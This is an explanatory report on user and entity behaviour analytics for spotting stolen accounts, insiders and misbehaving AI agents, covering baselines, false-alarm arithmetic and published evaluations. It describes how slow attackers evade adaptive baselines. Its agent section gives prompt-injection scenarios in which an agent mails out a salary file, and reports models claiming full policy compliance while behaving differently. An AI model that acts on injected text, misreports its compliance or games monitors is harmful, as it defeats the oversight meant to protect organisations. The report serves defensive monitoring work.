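If a risk score has a six-hour half-life, only a sixteenth of the original risk remains after one day, so the system is almost useless against a thief who works slowly. Canale recommends a separate detector for slow attacks, because with a longer half-life the score would accumulate harmless signals faster than evidence of an attack. Splunk's score instead covers the past seven days.

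Before version 9.2, software from Elastic, another SIEM vendor, kept an entity's last score until a new alert prompted a recalculation, so an old incident could keep an account near the top of the list. Since 9.2, it has by default reset the score to zero when there is nothing new to count.

A small detail in the calculation can disable a detector. The model from Uppuluri and colleagues calculates each anomaly score from the previous one. In the published formula, if users stay equally alike or become more alike over a single period, the score falls to zero and can never rise again. A working version would need to keep the score slightly above zero.

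### Different limits for different people

The limit for an alert doesn't have to be the same for everyone. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) sets it with this formula, on a different scale from Canale's:

limit = 4.0 + role allowance + 1.2 × (trust − 0.5)

The role allowance is 0 for ordinary staff, 0.8 for analysts and 1.2 for administrators. Trust starts at 0.70 and changes after each confirmed case. The limit is therefore 4.24 for a new ordinary staff member and 5.44 for a new administrator.

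Administrators do many unusual things for legitimate reasons, so a higher limit for them should reduce false alarms. But a thief can do the most damage with an administrator's account. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises watching such accounts closely, yet this formula requires more evidence before anyone investigates them. A company that uses role allowances could compensate with strict rules for the most dangerous actions, such as copying the password database.

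### New employees

A new employee does almost everything for the first time, and z-scores based on only a few days of data are unreliable. If she downloads 38, 40 and 42 files on her first three days, the standard deviation is 2, and 50 downloads on the fourth day produce a z-score of 5.

Sentinel labels accounts that are less than 30 days old. The label helps an analyst interpret an alert, but these accounts still have too little history to show what is normal for them. Elastic's *What is user behavior analytics (UBA)?* recommends comparing new accounts with their peers until they have enough data of their own.

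Canale's database baselines use a more detailed version of this idea. If an account has fewer than five past readings of a table at a particular hour, the software uses the account's readings of that table at other hours. If those are too few, it uses the account's activity on other tables, and finally other accounts' use of the same table. Each step provides more data but is less specific to the account. Comparison with other accounts may not help when someone has a unique role, such as a company's only lawyer.

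### When normal behaviour changes

An established employee's normal behaviour can also change until it no longer matches the baseline. *METANOIA* (2025), which describes an intrusion detection system designed for concept drift, gives the examples of a user who switches to a different work environment or starts using new software. An AI agent's normal behaviour may change from task to task.

An outdated baseline produces more false positives the longer a system uses it. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) reports a simulation in which harmless activity changed suddenly on day 5, 10 or 15, as it might after a merger or a move to new software. Earlier changes led to more false positives by the end of the simulation.

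Combining signals limits the false alarms caused by legitimate changes in behaviour. When Canale simulated a service launch, a reorganisation and a holiday, false alarms from detectors that compared each entity with its own past rose from 317 to 393 a day. Those from the combined risk score rose only from 30 to 35, because one unfamiliar event was usually not enough to trigger an alert. Elastic points out that peer comparison should also help when a whole team changes its habits together.

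These measures reduce false alarms but do not update the baseline. *METANOIA* argues that collecting ever more training data or restricting what users may do is impractical, and instead uses incremental learning, in which the model keeps updating as new logs arrive. But it warns that simply adding incremental learning to an anomaly detector makes it worse at finding intrusions, because the detector can also learn from an attacker's activity. Some earlier systems relied on people to guide the retraining.

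### Slow and fast updating

One common way to update a baseline is to move the average a little towards each new value:

new average = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old average

The number α sets how quickly the average responds to new values. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* uses an α of 0.08, so each new value contributes 8% of the next average.

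For example, suppose the system updates the sales manager's average of 40 downloads once a day, keeps the standard deviation at 12 and raises an alert when z is above 3. The table compares α = 0.08 with a faster setting of 0.30. The calculation is illustrative and leaves out ordinary day-to-day variation.

| | Slow (α = 0.08) | Fast (α = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Days of false alarms if her job changes and she now makes 88 downloads a day | 4 | 1 |
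| Largest daily increase a thief can make without an alert | About 2.9 downloads | About 10.8 downloads |
| Downloads a day the thief can reach after 30 days | About 126 | About 364 |

Fast updating avoids three days of false alarms after a legitimate change, but it lets a patient thief steal far more. SRI, which developed NIDES, warns in slides that an attacker could also slowly widen the normal range. If the thief's irregular activity doubled the manager's standard deviation to 24, a day with 88 downloads would have a z-score of 2 instead of 4.

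SRI suggested several remedies. A trend test looks for gradual change over a longer period. Comparing the thief's 126 downloads with the manager's original average of 40 would give a z of about 7, even though no single day had triggered an alert. A group profile would show that her colleagues' downloads had not risen. A fixed rule could forbid certain actions, no matter how gradually the account had worked up to them.

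A system can also leave flagged activity out of the baseline until an analyst has reviewed it. This keeps an attack that triggers an alert from being learned as normal, but it doesn't help against one that never does. If analysts don't have time to review the alerts, an employee who changes roles will keep triggering the same false alarm because the system never learns her new routine.

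## How accurately does it detect stolen accounts and insiders?

Nearly every account in a company is harmless on any given day, so a detector with a low false positive rate can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) argued that false alarms limit an intrusion detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

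### The base-rate calculation

The base rate is the share of accounts that attackers control. Suppose a company has 10,000 active accounts and an attacker controls one of them today. The company's detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

- It has a 90% chance of flagging the stolen account, which is 0.9 real alerts a day on average.
- It flags 1% of the 9,999 harmless accounts, which is about 100 false alarms a day.

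Precision is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 100), or about 0.9%. If b is the base rate, the general formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is:

precision = (b × recall) / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

The next table keeps recall at 90% and changes only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
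| 0.01% | 1 | 47% |
| 0.009% | 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% |

For half its alerts to be real, the detector can flag only about one in every 11,000 harmless accounts. Catching every stolen account would raise the original detector's precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

Accuracy can mislead when very few accounts are stolen. The original detector gives the right answer for about 9,900 of the 10,000 accounts, so a vendor could truthfully call it "99% accurate". A program that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate, because it would be right about 9,999 of the accounts, but it would never find a stolen one.

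The result also depends on how often attacks happen. If attackers took over one account a month instead of one a day, the same detector would raise about 3,000 false alarms a month and have a 90% chance of finding the one stolen account.

### Records, accounts and hours

Axelsson based his calculation on log entries rather than accounts. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users whose computers wrote 1,000,000 log entries a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten entries, so only 20 entries in a million belonged to an attack. Even with perfect recall, the detector needed a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. At the same false positive rate, lowering recall to 70% reduced that share only to 58%.

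He assumed that operators would tolerate at most one false alarm for every real one. Nobody had tested this on security staff, so he relied on research into the control of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

Axelsson then compared this standard with published test results. Every anomaly detector he plotted had a false positive rate at least ten times too high. Those detectors are now more than 25 years old, and he found only one well-founded study of anomaly detection to draw on. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about current products, although the arithmetic still applies to them.

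He also pointed out that someone using a stolen account would probably affect far more than ten records. UEBA takes advantage of this by collecting evidence about an account over hours or days. In the 10,000-account company, the odds that any particular account is the stolen one start at 1 to 9,999. A warning sign 100 times more common on stolen accounts than on others raises the odds to about 1 to 100. A second sign of the same strength, if it is independent of the first, raises them to about 1 to 1.

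The number of false alarms also depends on the unit being scored, so two products with the same advertised false positive rate can create very different amounts of work. At a 1% rate, a detector that scores 10,000 accounts once a day produces 100 false alarms a day. If it scores them every hour over an eight-hour day, it makes 80,000 decisions and produces 800 false alarms.

### How tests can flatter a detector

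Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new, which is what anomaly detectors need to do. They also warned that errors do unusually serious harm in intrusion detection, that normal activity varies enormously, and that researchers have little realistic public data for testing. They were writing about network traffic, but monitoring people's accounts raises the same problems.

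Daniel Arp and colleagues reviewed thirty papers from leading security conferences in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022) and found ten common faults. One was ignoring the base rate. Several others can affect tests of behaviour analytics:

- Researchers choose a detector's settings using the same data they later test it on.
- They compare a new method with a weak version of the old one.
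- The detector learns an accidental feature of the dataset, such as a username format that only the attackers have.
- The test takes place only in a laboratory, so nobody learns how the detector copes with real conditions.

How researchers define an attack can also distort recall. In *ProvAgent*, Yan, An and colleagues (2026) criticised studies of attacks on individual computers for counting port scans, in which an intruder checks which network services a machine offers, as part of the attack. Suppose an intrusion produces 10,000 log entries from scans and 20 from the theft itself. A detector that finds only the scans has a recall of 99.8% if researchers count entries, but it has missed the theft. Yan and colleagues were introducing a competing detector, but the problem exists whichever detector is better.

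A test can also understate how common false alarms are in practice. Axelsson discussed a DARPA evaluation in which signature-based detectors found far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them, but did not raise more false alarms. He suspected that false alarms had not increased because the organisers had changed the attacks but not the harmless traffic. If so, the test would have missed many of the false alarms that occur in practice, because new harmless activity often causes them.

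### A test with 26 types of attack

Canale's simulation avoids some of these faults. It counts whole attacks rather than log entries, compares behaviour analytics with well-maintained rules, and reports recall with false alarms limited to ten a day. The study is a preprint, and Canale is both its only author and the author of the design it tests. The code and result files are public, so others can check them.

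The overall results are only partly about stolen accounts and insiders, because ten of the 26 types of attack in the simulated company's logs involve people's accounts. In one, an account logs in from Zurich and then from São Paulo 40 minutes later. In another, an administrator uses emergency access when there is no emergency. Eight types involve services and machines, such as a program that reads 10 to 30 times its usual amount of data. The other eight involve malicious code inside the company's servers.

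Canale also inserted harmless activity that resembles an attack, including nightly backups, new software and engineers responding to genuine emergencies. Each test covered 36 simulated hours, but only attacks in the 24 hours after the learning period counted. Together, ten tests with different staff, schedules and attacks gave the detectors 359 attacks to find.

The next table shows each detector's results at its normal setting and the share of attacks it found before exceeding the budget.

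| Detector | False alarms a day | Attacks found | Found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Sequence model | 14,000 | 58% | 4% |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Isolation Forest | 270 | 36% | 3% |
| Tuned rules | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Combined risk score, untuned rules | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Combined risk score, tuned rules | 11 | 63% | 63% |
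| The same, with risk spreading to linked entities | 19 | 71% | 71% |

"Tuned" means the software learned which rules often fired on harmless activity and stopped applying them to the accounts or machines involved. Security teams make similar exceptions by hand.

Behaviour baselines alone found more than half the attacks, but they produced more than one false alarm per employee per day. Within the budget, they found only 7%. Combining them with tuned rules raised this to 63%.

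The tuned rules alone found 52%, so the combined score added 11 percentage points. The improvement would have looked far larger against untuned rules, which found nothing within the budget. The combined score adds the baselines and also accumulates evidence over several hours, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

Adding up small signs helped detect attacks that no single sign revealed. Canale created groups of three faint anomalies, spread over several hours, on the same account or device. The combined score with untuned rules detected 70% of the groups.

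Spreading risk between linked accounts and machines helped most when an attack crossed different parts of the company, such as administrative tools and production servers. Within the budget, it raised recall on these attacks from 62% to 81%. For attacks confined to one part of the company, recall rose only from 63% to 66%.

The detectors were poor at finding impossible travel. Only the sequence model caught many of these cases, and it raised 14,000 false alarms a day. It was reacting to the order of events rather than to the travel itself. The study did not include a simple travel-speed check, which might have done much better.

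### Setting the limit in advance

The figures for recall within ten false alarms a day use a limit chosen after seeing which alerts were real. A SOC can't do this in practice, so Canale also chose limits using three of the simulated periods and applied them unchanged to the other seven.

The combined score with tuned rules still found 61% of attacks, with an average of 9.4 false alarms a day. With risk spreading, it found 71%, with 10.9 a day. Both versions went over the budget in some of the seven periods, so a limit set in advance controlled the average number of false alarms better than the number on a particular day.

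The tuned rules found only 43% in this test, but they raised just 0.4 false alarms a day, far fewer than the budget allowed. Many of their alerts had identical scores, and the software had to keep or reject each tied group as a whole. Part of their disadvantage may therefore come from coarse scoring, which a company could improve.

A false-alarm budget also doesn't count the time analysts spend on several alerts about the same attack. Canale grouped alerts about the same entity within 24 hours and calculated how many attacks a team would find if it opened only the ten highest-scoring groups each day. Tuned rules found 25% of attacks and the combined score 21%, but the combined score with risk spreading found 46%. Whether rules or combined scores do better therefore depends partly on how a team organises its work.

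### Attacks that nobody had tuned for

Anomaly detection is supposed to be good at finding new attacks. To test this, Canale finished writing and tuning the rules when the simulation had 16 types of attack, then added the other ten.

| Detector | Recall on the first 16 types | Recall on the ten later types |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned rules | 85% | 22% |
| Combined risk score, tuned rules | 90% | 22% |
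| The same, with risk spreading | 97% | 30% |

The behaviour baselines did not prevent this fall in the combined score. On the later attacks, it did no better than the rules unless risk could spread between entities.

The later attacks may also have been harder to detect for reasons unrelated to tuning. Three types were the bulk data thefts that the original baselines did not measure. Three others, including impossible travel, were detectable almost only with the sequence model. The results therefore can't show how much recall the system lost from being tuned for other attacks.

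Recall fell in the same way in longer tests that included late log entries, a company reorganisation and a holiday. The system that Canale recommends found 88% of attacks of the first 16 types (113 of 128), but only 17% of attacks of the later types (14 of 81). On three new periods simulated after the design was final, its detectors found 84% and 19% respectively.

### How realistic is the simulation?

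The simulated company has about 35 attacks a day among only 200 employees. This high rate makes it possible to measure recall in a short test, but it also makes the alerts look much more useful than they would be in a real company. If there were one attack a month and the combined score with tuned rules still raised 11 false alarms a day, analysts would investigate about 330 false alarms for each attack, and the system would miss more than a third of the attacks.

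Logging is also unusually complete. The company records activity on its laptops, networks, administrative tools and servers, and the entries contain the identifiers needed to connect them. Removing the server records cut the combined score's recall from 72% to 28%. Recall fell much less with ordinary delays and losses, from 62% to 58% when some entries arrived hours late and 2% never arrived.

The simulated employees are more alike than real people. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly activity is spread, with 0 meaning that everyone is equally active. It is 0.05 in the simulation and between 0.25 and 0.70 in the outside datasets Canale used for comparison. The detectors ranked in the same order when the simulated employees varied more.

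A simulation can also contain accidental clues about which entries are attacks. Canale looked for them by training simple models on one kind of information at a time. A model that used only identifiers ranked an attack entry above a harmless one 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The figure was 63% for timing alone and 72% for content alone. Accidental clues may have helped the detectors a little, but they don't seem to explain most of the results.

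Company size also affects recall. Canale multiplied the staff and traffic by ten but kept the budget at ten false alarms a day. Recall within the budget then fell from 62% to 32% for a version of the combined score that sends the most serious rule matches straight to analysts. A larger company would probably have more analysts, so a fixed budget may overstate the problem. But to keep its original recall, the company would need more analysts or a better ranking of alerts.

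### CERT: synthetic insiders

Researchers need labelled attacks to measure recall, but companies rarely publish records of their employees or of insiders they have caught. One of the main public alternatives is the CERT insider threat dataset, named after a security research division at Carnegie Mellon University. *Bridging the Gap* (2013), by Joshua Glasser and Brian Lindauer, describes how to generate this kind of data.

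Version r4.2 contains 17 months of logins, file activity, emails, web visits and device use for about 1,000 simulated employees, including 70 malicious insiders. Canale let the detectors learn from 30 days of this data and tested them on the rest. The rules from the simulated company did not fit the new logs, so the detectors could use only behaviour.

| Detector | False alarms a day | Insiders found | Found within ten false alarms a day |
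|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | 12,399 | 100% | 1% |
| Behaviour baselines | 291 | 89% | 53% |
| Isolation Forest | 23 | 17% | 13% |
| Combined risk score with risk spreading | 5.4 | 47% | 47% |
| Combined risk score | 1.5 | 46% | 46% |
| Combined risk score, stronger discount for frequent rules | 0.9 | 30% | 30% |

The sequence model found every insider but raised more than 12,000 false alarms a day. The baselines found 89% of insiders with nearly 300 false alarms a day, and only about one in 200 of their alerts concerned an insider. A paper could report the detection rates without mentioning the false alarms. The dataset averages about one insider case a week, so its base rate is much closer to real life than the simulated company's.

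Canale concludes that the combined score trades recall for fewer false alarms, as it did in the simulation. It has about half the recall of the baselines and roughly a fiftieth of their false alarms. But at a budget of ten alarms a day, the baselines alone found more insiders than any version of the combined score. The version with the strongest discount for frequent rules, which worked best in the simulated company, found the fewest insiders of the three.

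The combined score is still better for a team that can handle only one or two false alarms a day. Over the whole test, it raised roughly 23 false alarms for each insider it found. The baselines could raise up to about 130 for each insider at the ten-a-day limit.

Success on CERT may not carry over to real employees, because both the ordinary work and the crimes are artificial.

### Los Alamos: real logins

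Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, released records of real computer use in *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events* (2015). Its 1.05 billion login records cover 58 days, and each lists the user, the computers at both ends of the connection and whether the login succeeded. The data also label a red team's activity, so researchers can test detectors on simulated attacks against a real organisation.

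Canale used the first seven days for learning. That left 169 cases of red-team activity to detect.

- The behaviour baselines found 37% of the cases, with 32,000 false alarms a day.
- The Isolation Forest found 34%, with 3,700 false alarms a day.
- The sequence model found 18%, with 30,000 false alarms a day.
- The combined risk score, with the stronger discount for frequent rules, raised about three alerts a day and found nothing.

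None of these detectors found any cases when limited to ten false alarms a day, or even 100. Adding the graph model's predictions to the combined score produced the only success within either limit. That version raised one correct alert, about an account the red team was using, and 7.5 false alarms a day. The evidence behind the correct alert covered 19 of the 169 cases.

The baselines' failure illustrates the base-rate problem. The laboratory recorded about 18 million logins a day. If each alert concerned one login, 32,000 false alarms would mean that the baselines wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of logins. With so many logins, even that low a false positive rate produces more alerts than any team could investigate.

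Most of the false alarms came from people and programs using a computer they had not used before. The red team's logins looked much like millions of legitimate first-time connections. First-time alerts were so common that the combined score gave each one almost no weight, and there was no other evidence to add.

The graph model's good result on one task could be misleading about how well it detects attacks. It ranked real connections above ones that never happened 94% of the time, so it had learned a lot about ordinary logins. But it ranked the red team's connections above harmless ones only 56% of the time.

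These results are a serious warning against relying on login behaviour alone, but they are not a full test of UEBA. Canale used only the login records, although the release includes other kinds of log. The detectors also had no directory of job roles or device owners and no tuned rules. The combined score might have found more of the attacks with these additions, but Canale didn't test this.

### Evidence from real deployments

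Evidence from companies that use behaviour analytics every day is thin. Neither Axelsson nor Canale measured how well a commercial UEBA product helped a working SOC find stolen accounts or insiders.

Recall is hard to measure in a real company because nobody knows how many attacks the detector missed. If a SOC finds eight stolen accounts in a year, its recall is 80% if there were ten, but 8% if there were a hundred. Precision is easier to estimate, since analysts investigate the alerts and can record which ones were real. But their verdicts can be wrong, particularly when an insider has a plausible explanation.

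The PRODIGAL experiments used real employees' records but did not establish how many false alarms a SOC would face. Some of the most encouraging early results came from tests that monitored software rather than people. Axelsson described tests on nine Unix programs, using records mostly from working systems, in which one method came close to the low false positive rate he considered necessary. Like SRI's tests on disguised programs, these are weak evidence of how well detection works on employees' accounts.

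*99% False Positives* (2022), by Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic, is a qualitative study of how SOC analysts see security alarms in general, so the 99% in its title is not a measured error rate for behaviour analytics.

A company can estimate its own recall by hiring a red team to use real accounts without warning the analysts. This tests the detector with the company's actual logs and staff. But if the red team uses attacks that the security team has prepared for, the result will overstate how well the company would detect new ones.

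## How does the behaviour of an AI agent differ from that of a person or a server?

A payroll clerk keeps roughly the same hours every week, and a backup server copies the same folders every night. An AI agent can run at any hour, like the server, but it chooses its own steps for each task, more like the clerk. A baseline designed for either one can therefore misclassify the agent's behaviour.

### What baselines assume about people

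Baselines for employees work because most people keep regular hours, connect from a few familiar places, work at human speed, stay in one role and use their own account. In *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an August 2026 opinion article in TechRadar, Findlay Whitelaw of the vendor Exabeam argues that agents don't fit this pattern.

An employee who is online at 3 a.m. may be worth checking on, but Whitelaw points out that the hour means little for an agent that runs around the clock. The hour is still informative for other agents. If an agent starts at 06:00 every weekday to read new invoices, a run at midnight would be more unusual than a late login by a clerk. An assistant that acts only when someone gives it a task will roughly keep that person's hours.

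Location can mislead in two ways. If the clerk logs in from Leeds while her agent uses her account from a data centre in Virginia, a travel-speed check will report an impossible journey. If the agent runs on her own laptop, its network address is the same as hers, so location can't tell them apart.

An agent can work much faster than a person can read and type, and may contact dozens of services within seconds as part of one job. A limit that catches a thief opening several hundred drawings in an hour could flag a document-sorting agent every few minutes. If the company raises the limit to suit the agent, a thief who steals the agent's credentials can open just as many files without being flagged. A check that recognises a clerk by her typing rhythm doesn't work on an agent that calls the payroll system directly, because the agent doesn't type.

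A clerk's role may stay the same for years, and a server's usually stays the same until engineers install something new. A general-purpose agent may switch from checking an invoice to booking a flight to writing code within ten minutes. Its permissions can also grow. Whitelaw describes an agent that starts out retrieving information and is later allowed to trigger business processes. Peer groups based on department or job title don't suit such an agent, although a company could group its agents by purpose.

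### Whose action was it?

The remaining assumption, that each account belongs to one actor, fails when an agent uses delegated credentials. Suppose the sales manager from the earlier examples, who averages 40 downloads a day with a standard deviation of 12, lets an agent use her account on half her working days, and the total on those days is about 400. If the logs don't separate her downloads from the agent's, the account's average becomes 220 and its standard deviation about 180. With an alert limit of three standard deviations above the average, the number of downloads a thief can make in a day without an alert rises from 76 to 760.

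The company can avoid this by recording both the person and the agent in every log entry and keeping a baseline for each. But Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* that an agent may open a system that the person who assigned the task never uses directly. To assess that, the security team may also need to know what the agent was assigned to do, whose permissions it used and how opening the system fitted that task.

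When agents start other agents, there are more steps to trace between a person's request and the resulting action. For example, a clerk might ask an assistant for a month-end report. The assistant starts one agent to query the payroll database and another to search her mailbox. The second agent reads an email containing a prompt injection and sends a salary file to an outside address. If the logs contain only the account name, the clerk appears to have stolen the file. To clear her, investigators need a record that links the outgoing email to the mailbox agent, that agent to the assistant, and the assistant to her request.

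Some agents exist only for one job. Pogorelec cites a software company's security chief who described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a company can create and delete on demand. The security team may see the network traffic and still struggle to tell which agent produced it. Such an agent has no history of its own, so a useful baseline has to come from earlier agents with the same instructions, tools and model, much as a new employee's comes from colleagues. After an alert, an analyst can phone an employee, but if an agent no longer exists, the analyst has only its trace, if someone kept it.

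*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) argues that common login and permission standards can't handle this because they were designed for human users and conventional applications. The permissions are too broad and too fixed for agents that delegate work and exist only briefly. Huang and colleagues have a reason to stress these faults because they propose a replacement, but companies also report the gap in attribution.

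Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes a survey of 600 chief information security officers by Trellix, a security vendor. Of these officers, 79% said AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. Companies that had insider incidents attributed an average of 28% of them to AI or other autonomous systems. But 63% of respondents said they couldn't see well enough how employees use AI tools, so some may not know which incidents involved an agent.

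### The same email in two tasks

Even with perfect attribution, an agent's overall history can hide an unusual action. In an invented example, an agent has completed 800 runs, half scheduling meetings and half checking invoices. It sent email in 240 of the scheduling runs and none of the invoice runs. Today, it sends an email while checking an invoice.

A detector can measure how unexpected this is with surprise, which it calculates from the probability p of the event:

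surprise = −log₂(p)

Surprise is measured in bits. An event with a 50% chance has a surprise of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. The calculation fails if the estimated probability is zero, as it would be for an email in an invoice run, because none of the 400 past invoice runs included one. Add-one smoothing avoids this by adding two imaginary runs to the history, one with an email and one without, so the estimate becomes (0 + 1) / (400 + 2), or about 0.25%.

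| History used | Runs | Runs with email | Estimated probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 800 | 240 | 30% | 1.7 bits |
| Scheduling runs | 400 | 240 | 60% | 0.7 bits |
| Invoice runs | 400 | 0 | 0.25% | 8.7 bits |

The email looks ordinary against the agent's whole history, but given the agent's task, it is almost as unlikely as getting heads on nine coin tosses in a row. The same reasoning applies to people, but most people's jobs don't change from one hour to the next, as an agent's task can.

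The result depends on how much history each task has. After only 20 invoice runs without an email, the surprise would be 4.5 bits. Even after 400 runs without an email, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that checks 400 invoices a day would send about three harmless emails a day, perhaps to ask suppliers about missing order numbers, and each could trigger an alert.

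The detector also needs the task as an input, and the safest source is a record of the assignment. If the detector infers the task from the agent's actions, the email itself could make the run look like scheduling. And if an attacker plants instructions in a meeting invitation, the agent sends its email during a scheduling run, where the surprise is only 0.7 bits. The detector could catch this attack only if the baseline included who receives the emails.

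### How much do identical runs vary?

The email example treats runs of the same task as comparable. Several researchers have tested this by giving an agent the same task repeatedly. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models each attempt 200 questions ten times. Each question required facts from more than one document, and the agent could only search, retrieve a document or submit an answer. Over ten attempts at a question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions, GPT-5 took 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2.

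That is a lot of variation for tasks that usually took four or five steps. But counting different sequences treats a tiny change the same as a completely different approach. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much the runs differed. Six models each performed 19 office tasks ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models.

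One of Yagubyan's measures compares the order in which two runs use their tools. It counts the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. If one run finds an email, looks up the sender and creates a meeting, and another skips the lookup, the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Another measure compares the details of each tool call, such as a date or a search phrase. It divides the number of details the calls share by the number of distinct details across the two calls.

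| Type of task | Similarity of tool order | Similarity of details |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Finding information | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Deliberately vague requests | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| All tasks | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The agents were fairly consistent in which tools they used but less so in what they asked the tools to do. Yagubyan found no significant link between variation in these requests and failure, since two differently worded searches may find the same contact. For security, though, the details of a request can matter more than the tool. An agent that sends the supplier list to a thief uses the same email tool as one that sends it to the finance director. A baseline built on tool names will be steadier but miss this difference, while one built on every detail will produce more false alarms. A sensible compromise would be to profile a few details that should rarely change, such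 as the recipient's domain.

Yagubyan also found that 60% of differences began in the first two steps, and suggested comparing those steps with a reference run. The comparison could reveal an agent that misunderstood its task. It is less suited to detecting prompt injection, which can take effect only after the agent has read the planted text, possibly many steps into the run.

Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies and may behave more or less consistently. The models Mehta and Yagubyan tested were also set to choose with a good deal of randomness, as many deployed agents are. A company would need to measure how much its own agents vary at the settings it uses.

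### When the model changes

An agent's habits can change overnight when its operator switches to a new model, whereas an employee who changes jobs usually needs time to develop new ones. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 runs in which coding agents tried to fix software faults. It compared different models and settings on the same 110 tasks. It also varied the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools and carries out its actions.

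| Change | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Average actions per run | 24.4 | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | File reads that used a command for selecting lines | 6.9% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 from medium to extra-high reasoning effort | Average actions per run | 24.2 | 43.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 from a generic harness to Claude Code | Edits made with the harness's own editing tool | 37.0% | 92.4% |

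None of these changes was an attack, but any of them could make an old baseline wrong. Changing the effort setting nearly doubled the number of actions, even though the model stayed the same. Some updates have little effect, such as the one from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which hardly changed the average number of actions at medium effort.

An AI agent's behaviour can change when its model is replaced, even if its instructions stay the same. Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, kept each agent's persona, memory and rules the same and changed only the model. In 5,760 runs with three models, they tested whether agents followed policies under pressure in twelve regulated fields. Some switches changed the agents' decisions significantly and others didn't. Every model claimed to comply fully, so asking the agents about their behaviour would not have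 revealed the change.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns industrial equipment, warns that cloud providers may change a model without notice. It recommends fixing the model version where possible, recording it with every decision and replaying a set of recorded scenarios after each update. If the log includes the version, a detector can at least keep separate baselines for the old and new models.

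*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter response. When the provider releases a new version of the model, the company would suspend the agent, discard its baseline and build a new one before letting the agent work again. According to the paper, comparing the new model with the old baseline could cause false alarms or, worse, leave the company believing it is still protected. But stopping the agent's work each time may be hard to justify if a provider releases several updates a year and some change very little.

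Changes to the agent's instructions can have similar effects. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) tested revisions to Skills, files of instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of work. With the revised files, four agents took the required action an average of 23 percentage points more often and ran fewer commands. These changes were intended, but a detector without a record of the edit would detect only that the agents' behaviour had changed.

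### Are agents harder or easier to profile than people?

In *Why AI Agents Behave Like Insiders in the Agentic Enterprise*, Willbanks (2026) argues that agents are harder to monitor because their route through a task varies, they don't pause as a person would, and they produce large amounts of legitimate activity with valid credentials. She works in product marketing at Exabeam, which sells software for monitoring agents. In her example, a developer's assistant that has been summarising code later opens repositories it has never used, calls unfamiliar services and sends data outside the company, but each step could be part of a new assignment.

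An analyst can check whether an employee is working from a strange location or at an odd hour, but these clues are weaker for an agent. The other clues vary even when the agent repeats the same task. A detector must collect enough runs to allow for this variation, and a model update can then make those runs obsolete.

Huang and colleagues partly support the opposite view, calling agents "more predictable in some respects" than users because agents follow programmed objectives and constraints. They offer no measurements of this predictability, and they add that agents also make more sophisticated evasion possible.

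The argument is most convincing for an agent with a narrow job. An invoice agent may have only four tools: for reading a mailbox, querying the supplier database, preparing payments and requesting approval. Its operator knows before the first run that it has no reason to open the engineering drawings, whereas nobody could list everything a clerk might legitimately do. The operator can also run the agent on hundreds of old invoices to get a baseline the same day, and repeat this after a model update, which a company can't do with a clerk.

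Badertdinov and Golubev provide some of the best evidence that an agent's behaviour can be stable. They repeatedly split the runs of the same agent, with the same model, harness and settings, into two halves. The halves differed clearly on at least three of six measures in only 0.78% of comparisons, while pairs of agents with different models but similar success rates differed this much in 96.7%. Profiles from one set of software projects also identified the right agent out of 111 on other projects 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance, though differences in the mix of tasks may have made this easier.

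These profiles average many runs, so they could help a company notice that someone has replaced an agent's model or changed its settings. They are less useful for detecting a prompt injection that affects one run in several hundred, because the average would hardly change.

An agent's tools may also be less fixed than the argument assumes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tested agents as their tools changed. Adding tools, merging them or rewriting their descriptions disrupted stable workflows, and the agents made many redundant mistakes through trial and error. A detector might treat a burst of failed requests as a sign of an intruder exploring the system.

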